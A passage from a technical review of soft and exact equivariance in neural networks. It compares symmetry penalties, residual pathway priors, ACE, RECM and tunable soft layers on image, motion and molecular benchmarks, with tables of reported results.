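| Task | Misleading feature | Familiar data, no penalty | Familiar data, penalty | Shifted data, no penalty | Shifted data, penalty |
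|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | Picture quality | 2 | 13 | 65 | 28 |
| Child or adult (stick figures) | Movement | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2 | 6 | 39 | 24 |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 24 | 30 | 52 | 30 |

The penalty reduced the error on shifted data in every task and raised it on familiar data, where the misleading feature had been useful. The improvement required few pairs. For the stick figures, 50 pairs among 20,000 training images were enough.

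Most of these pairs were different pictures of the same person, and no formula turns one such picture into the other, so a designer has no group of transformations to build into the network. The penalty can still be used because it needs only a record of which pictures belong together. More precise pairs worked better. When each pair in the picture-quality task was one photograph saved at two compression levels, the error on shifted data fell to 13% instead of 28%.

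Adding the same compressed copies without a penalty did not help, because only pictures with glasses had them, so low quality still predicted glasses. Compressing the other pictures as well should have removed this correlation, but someone would first have to know that picture quality was the problem. For a known transformation such as rotation, training with the penalty needed fewer transformed copies than augmentation alone to reach the same test error. With few rotated digits in the training data, the penalised network had a 10% error on rotated test digits.

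### A shift that the training transformations did not match

Wang and colleagues tested whether a penalty helps when the transformations used in training only loosely resemble the shift. They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and penalised the squared change in logits when a filter removed fine texture. One version used a fixed filter, and another used whichever filter gave the highest loss.

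The table gives accuracy in per cent on four tests. One uses ordinary photographs, and another gives more weight to photographs with unusual textures. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains pictures that ImageNet networks usually get wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. ReBias is a method designed to stop networks from relying on texture.

| Method | Ordinary | Weighted towards unusual textures | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
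|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 41.1 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 41.8 |
| Fixed filter and penalty | 92.2 | 91.2 | 28.0 | 42.5 |
| Highest-loss filter and penalty | 92.8 | 91.6 | 28.8 | 43.2 |

The penalty with the highest-loss filter did best on three of the four tests, but ReBias did slightly better on ImageNet-A. The gains were modest. Accuracy on drawings rose by two points, about as much as on ordinary photographs, so the network may have become better at classification overall. The comparison did not include a network trained on filtered pictures without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from augmentation alone.

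The comparison doesn't include a built-in method either, although one is possible. The filters do not form a group, because removing texture cannot be undone, but a program could still apply the strongest filter to every picture before classifying it. The network would then receive the same input for every filtered version of a picture, but it would also lose the fine detail in ordinary photographs, which the penalised network can still use where it helps.

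## Symmetries that hold only in part

Turning a car about the vertical does not change how it drives on a flat road, but tipping it onto its side does, because gravity always pulls in the same direction. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) reports that, in data on vehicles, gravity made the symmetry under 3D rotation only approximate. Instruments can have the same effect. If a scanner blurs more along one axis than another, turning an object changes how sharp its parts look. Data preparation can also break a symmetry, for example when a program divides each coordinate by its own typical size.

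### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose a network predicts how soft objects settle, and gravity squashes each one to 20% of its height without changing its width. A point 1 cm above the centre ends up 0.2 cm above it, and a point 1 cm to the side stays where it is. The second point is the first one turned by 90 degrees, so a rotation-equivariant network has to scale both distances by the same factor, whatever its weights. The best single factor is 0.6, which puts each point 0.4 cm from its correct position, and training cannot reduce this error.

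If gravity is known to break the symmetry, a simple repair is to give the network the direction of gravity as a second input that rotates with the object. Rotating both inputs together rotates the result, so the symmetry is exact again.

Without such a repair, how harmful the constraint is depends on the amount of data. In the model with two input features, let the true weights be 0.55 and 0.45, so that swapping the features changes the answer slightly. Training on a few noisy examples might give 0.7 and 0.3. If the learned weights differ by d, the squared error from getting this difference wrong is ½(d − 0.1)², as shown in the table.

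| Model | Few noisy examples | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.045 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Hard constraint | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With few examples, the constraint does better than no penalty because noise distorts the weights more than the constraint does. With unlimited data, the constraint does worst of the three. The penalty is perfect in the first column only because this λ happens to shrink a difference of 0.4 to the true value of 0.1. With unlimited data, the same λ shrinks the true difference to 0.025, so the best λ falls as the data grow.

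A badly wrong symmetry can prevent learning almost entirely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) describes a test in which the environment mirrored a robot's camera image at random, while the right action stayed the same. The built-in symmetry forced the control program to mirror its action whenever the image was mirrored, so it barely learned. An ordinary convolutional network learned a useful policy.

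A local break in symmetry can also cause errors elsewhere. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) gives the example of a grid where the goal moves by a quarter turn but the obstacles stay in place. The value of each square depends on the squares it leads to, so errors that start at the obstacles spread to the surrounding squares.

### A test with an adjustable break

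Hongbo Wang, in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, measured the cost of a break by adding one to an artificial world. The correct motion of a point x was

symmetric motion − g (e · x) e

where e is a fixed axis and g sets the strength of the break, from 0 to 0.8. As g rose, the exactly equivariant network's error at familiar orientations grew 55-fold in two dimensions and 604-fold in three.

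Wang also trained softened networks, which add an unconstrained path and penalise its size with a weight β of 1, 0.01 or 0.0001. At the strongest break, the softest network's error was 225 times lower than the exact network's in two dimensions and 431 times lower in three. This error was close to the exact network's error with no break. As g rose, the error stayed nearly flat with the two smaller weights, but a weight of 1 was too heavy to prevent an increase.

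The networks ranked differently on unseen orientations. The exact network's error on these was 1.00 times its error on familiar orientations in two dimensions, and at most 1.5 times in three. This ratio rose steadily as the penalty weakened, towards the unconstrained network's ratios of 34 to 45 in two dimensions and 52 to 71 in three.

When the symmetry is strongly broken, these ratios make the exact network look better than it is. A softened network whose error at familiar orientations is 225 times lower than the exact network's can have a ratio of 45 and still make errors five times smaller at unseen orientations. When the symmetry is intact, the softened network lacks this advantage at familiar orientations, so its high ratio is a real disadvantage.

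In a second experiment, Hongbo Wang trained networks on 3D point clouds whose orientations spanned a quarter-circle and tested them on all orientations. The errors with 512 training examples were as follows.

| Break g | Exactly equivariant | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The equivariant network's error only doubled here, probably because it already made sizeable errors for other reasons. A slight asymmetry does the most harm when the model is otherwise accurate. At the strongest break, the two networks performed almost equally with 256 examples. Within the training range, the plain network was better at every strength of break once it had 32 examples.

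Because the symmetry was broken, Wang also had to generate new test examples at each orientation. Rotating an existing example and its answer together would have given another correct example only if the symmetry had held.

### A penalised free path

Wang's softened networks use residual pathway priors, which Finzi, Benton and Wilson proposed in 2021. The model is the sum of an equivariant part and a free part,

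f(x) = f_eq(x) + f_free(x)

and training adds the penalty β E [ ‖f_free(x)‖² ]. The equivariant part can explain the symmetric share of the data at no cost, so the free part is needed only for the rest.

In the two-feature model, this penalty shrinks the true difference D between the features' weights to D/(1 + β). A penalty weight of β = 1 therefore gives a quarter of the hard constraint's squared error, and β = 0.01 gives about a ten-thousandth. This fits the pattern in Wang's test.

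The penalty controls an average, and only indirectly. The equivariant part cancels out of the model's violation of the symmetry:

f(g·x) − ρ(g) f(x) = f_free(g·x) − ρ(g) f_free(x)

Training keeps the free part, f_free, small on the training data. If g·x has an orientation that never occurs in that data, nothing limits f_free(g·x), which explains the large errors at unseen orientations.

In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) compared this design with an exactly equivariant network at recognising 40 kinds of 3D object. They left the free path unconstrained during training. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89% on objects in a standard pose, where orientation is informative, and from 68% to 77% on randomly rotated objects, where the symmetry is exact. The second gain cannot come from fitting an asymmetry, so the free path must also have made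 training easier or given the network useful capacity.

The extra path roughly doubles the size of the model, as *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* points out.

### Starting free and tightening

Adaptive Constrained Equivariance (ACE), the method of Manolache and colleagues described earlier, gradually pushes γᵢ, the number that scales the free part of layer i, towards zero during training. If the data break the symmetry, γᵢ may keep oscillating around zero, or the multiplier that pushes it down may never settle at zero. Either is a sign that exact symmetry is too strict.

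For such data, ACE replaces the requirement γᵢ = 0 with

|γᵢ| ≤ uᵢ

where uᵢ is an allowance that training adjusts along with the weights. A larger allowance adds to the cost, so it grows only where it improves the predictions enough. At the solution it is proportional to the layer's multiplier, which means that the layers where the constraint hurts most get the most freedom.

Unlike the residual pathway penalty, this gives a worst-case guarantee. If no transformation lengthens a vector, and no free part returns an output longer than its input, then for every input x and every transformation in the group

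change ≤ 2Lγ (M + γ)^(L−1) ‖x‖

Here L is the number of layers, γ is the largest |γᵢ|, and M limits how much each part of a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With four layers and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.08‖x‖ for M = 1 but 0.65‖x‖ for M = 2. The bound loosens quickly with depth, so a small γ guarantees little in a deep network whose layers magnify differences. Manolache and colleagues measured the average change over five random rotations, and this average fell close to zero by the end of training.

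They tested the method on recorded human movement, where a network predicts how a runner's body will move next. Gravity and the ground make exact symmetry doubtful. The squared error (times 100) was 35.3 for their run of a fully equivariant network and 23.8 for the network with allowances. When they pushed every γᵢ towards zero, the error was 32.6, and removing the remaining free parts brought it back to 35.3. The allowances were largest in the first layers, while the later layers stayed nearly equivariant.

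### Letting the data set the amount of freedom

ACE still requires a choice between aiming for exact symmetry and allowing some deviation. Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation (RECM), from Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues, tries to make that choice from the data. Each layer is again a sum of an equivariant part and free parts, and a number α scales each free part. During training, RECM does the following:

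1. A small learned function r(z, y) gives a score to each pair of a layer's input z and the correct final answer y.
2. The program turns the pair by a few chosen transformations, scores the turned pairs, and subtracts their average score from the original score.
3. It keeps a running average h of these differences and computes α from h, so that α is zero when h is zero.

Suppose r scores how far a chair's legs point downwards, with 1 for straight down and 0 for sideways. The program uses two rotations, a quarter turn about a horizontal axis and a 60-degree turn about the vertical. Repeating and combining them can approximate any 3D rotation as closely as desired. An upright chair scores 0 after the first turn and 1 after the second, an average of ½, so the difference from its original score is 1 − ½ = 0.5. If all the chairs stand upright, h settles at 0.5 and the layer may use its free part.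 If the chairs have random orientations, turning them doesn't change the average score, so h and α go to zero.

Under assumptions about how training settles, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues prove that, when h is a single number, |α| ends up no larger than

2B · W₁(data, symmetrised data)

where B limits how quickly r can change, and W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the data and the same data spread evenly over all rotations. This limits the size of the free part rather than the change in output. If α reaches zero, the layer is exactly equivariant and the worst case is covered. Otherwise, a worst-case limit needs a further bound like the one for ACE.

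The table compares the methods on the movement data and on an exactly symmetric simulation of five charged particles. It reports squared errors, multiplied by 100 for the movement data and by 1,000 for the particles. The fixed schedule is an earlier method that loosens the constraint and then tightens it at preset times.

| Training | Particles | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equivariant | 5.6 | 33.9 | 8.1 |
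| Fixed schedule | 4.9 | 33.1 | 7.8 |
| ACE, towards exact symmetry | 3.8 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| ACE, with allowances | 3.8 | 23.8 | 7.4 |
| RECM | 3.7 | 22.6 | 6.6 |

RECM did best on all three, but for particles and running its lead over ACE is within the variation between runs. Its practical advantage is that it needs only one training run, whereas ACE needs two to find out which version suits the data.

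RECM has a drawback under distribution shift because it measures whether the training data are symmetric, rather than whether a transformation preserves the label. A chair that has fallen over is still a chair, but a training set of upright chairs is not symmetric under rotation, so RECM may relax the constraint even though a user would want it for fallen chairs. When the test orientations will differ from those in training, a user who knows that orientation doesn't affect the label should set the constraint directly rather than infer it from the data.

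### A limit built into the weights

*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* restricts which patterns in the input a layer can respond to. A small rotation changes an image x by approximately the angle times Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. A singular value decomposition of A sorts patterns by how strongly a small rotation changes them. On a ring of pixels around the centre, the rotation leaves uniform brightness unchanged but strongly changes a pattern of many narrow stripes. The layer can respond only to patterns whose singular value is below a cut-off b. Raising b takes the layer from nearly invariant to unconstrained. Equivariant layers use a similar restriction.

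For rotations in a plane, an invariant layer then satisfies

change / (size of the weights × size of the image) ≤ πb + remainder

for every angle and every image, so the limit applies to the worst case. The remainder comes from treating rotation as a small change. Since a rotation preserves lengths, the left side can never exceed 2, and the bound is informative over the full circle only if b is below about 0.64. The theorem also covers single layers, and errors can grow as they pass through a network.

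The experiments measured averages over random rotations. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, first on upright images and then on images rotated by up to 30 degrees. The learned-pose method uses an equivariant network to straighten each image before classification.

| Network | Original | Learned pose | Soft layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.7 / 77.3 | 76.5 / 75.8 | 82.3 / 80.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 82.8 | 83.2 / 82.5 | 85.3 / 84.4 |
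| ResNet-50 | 77.9 / 75.1 | 72.1 / 70.9 | 78.0 / 75.5 |

The soft layers improved both accuracies for every network, although the gain for ResNet-50 was small. They need no extra weights, and a designer can add them to a trained network.

The same paper compared exact and soft symmetry for predicting where pedestrians will walk. An exactly equivariant network had a larger average position error than an ordinary one in four of five scenes, while the soft version had the smallest error in all five. Exact symmetry may not have helped because streets and doorways have fixed directions.

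### A penalty in the wrong layer

The right amount of symmetry can also differ between layers. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images, usually by giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Researchers then test its features by training a linear classifier on them. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* added a penalty for violating equivariance and tried it at different depths. Applying the penalty at later layers made the features more equivariant but lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

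The two training goals conflict at the final layer. The ordinary objective trains the features toward f(g·x) = f(x), while the penalty trains them toward f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x). Both can hold only if ρ(g) leaves f(x) unchanged, in which case the features contain no information about orientation. The final features also no longer have the grid of image positions that a rotation would rearrange. A low equivariance error is therefore a poor goal in itself, and *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* likewise warns that it does not guarantee useful predictions.

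The remedy was to apply the penalty to a middle layer, which still has a grid, and apply only the ordinary objective to the final layer. The penalty uses quarter turns, mirror images and changes of scale, but not cropping. With MoCo-v3, a standard method, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.84 points and object detection by 1.7 points, while adding less than 1% to the computation. Moving the penalties of two older methods to a middle layer improved their accuracy too. The penalty is an average over random transformations, so it does not control the worst case.

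### Does built-in symmetry pay at scale?

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer and colleagues used the motion of rigid bodies to test whether building in a symmetry still helps when a large network might have enough data to learn it. According to Hongbo Wang's summary, equivariant networks needed less data, but augmentation closed that gap after enough passes through the data. For the same amount of computation, the equivariant networks did better at every budget tested.

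*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) gives more support to learning invariance through training. It found that model size, the amount of data and the training method can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. However, every class of model was less equivariant on new data than on its training data.

Wang's own small experiments suggest that the two sides are partly measuring different things. When augmentation covered all rotations, the plain network's average error fell below the equivariant network's as the data increased, but its violation of the symmetry was more than 100,000 times the equivariant network's at every amount of data. When the data covered only a limited range of orientations, the plain network's error over all orientations fell until about 2,000 examples, then rose to about four times the equivariant network's at 8,192.

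A small violation may be negligible in a single prediction, but a simulation feeds each prediction back into the network, and the violations add up. In Wang's two-dimensional test, the plain network's relative violation grew from 2% after one step to 37% after 16, while the equivariant network's stayed at the level of rounding error.

Molecules are the strongest case for building symmetry into a model, because the laws governing an isolated molecule have no preferred direction. Even so, some leading molecular models no longer build it in. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, among the cases where unconstrained networks trained more stably and performed better.

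They also describe a continuing dispute over conformer generation, which is predicting a molecule's stable 3D shapes from its chemical bonds. The table shows average results on a large set of drug-like molecules. Recall is the percentage of known shapes that the model finds, and precision is the percentage of its generated shapes that match a known one.

| Model | Built-in symmetry | Recall | Precision |
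|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion | Yes | 72.7 | 55.2 |
| MCF | No | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| ETFlow | Yes | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| ETFlow with RECM | Learned | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| DiTMC | Yes | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| DiTMC | No | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| DiTMC with RECM | Learned | 80.6 | 76.1 |

MCF, which has no built-in symmetry, outperformed an earlier equivariant model, but newer equivariant models then far exceeded its precision. These models differ in much more than symmetry, so the two ordinary versions of DiTMC are a closer comparison. Their harmonic means of recall and precision are almost equal, at 78.0 with the symmetry and 78.2 without it. RECM raises the harmonic mean to 78.3, but this gain is too small to settle the dispute.

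Some of the benefit of dropping the constraint may come from easier training. Manolache and colleagues relaxed the symmetry of SchNet, an older network that predicts molecular properties, during training and fully restored it at the end. The error fell on every property they tested. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread, it fell from 0.051 to 0.039. In the particle simulation, the same procedure with 5,000 examples matched ordinary equivariant training with 9,000. The final network was exactly symmetric in both cases, so the symmetry itself had not caused the higher error.
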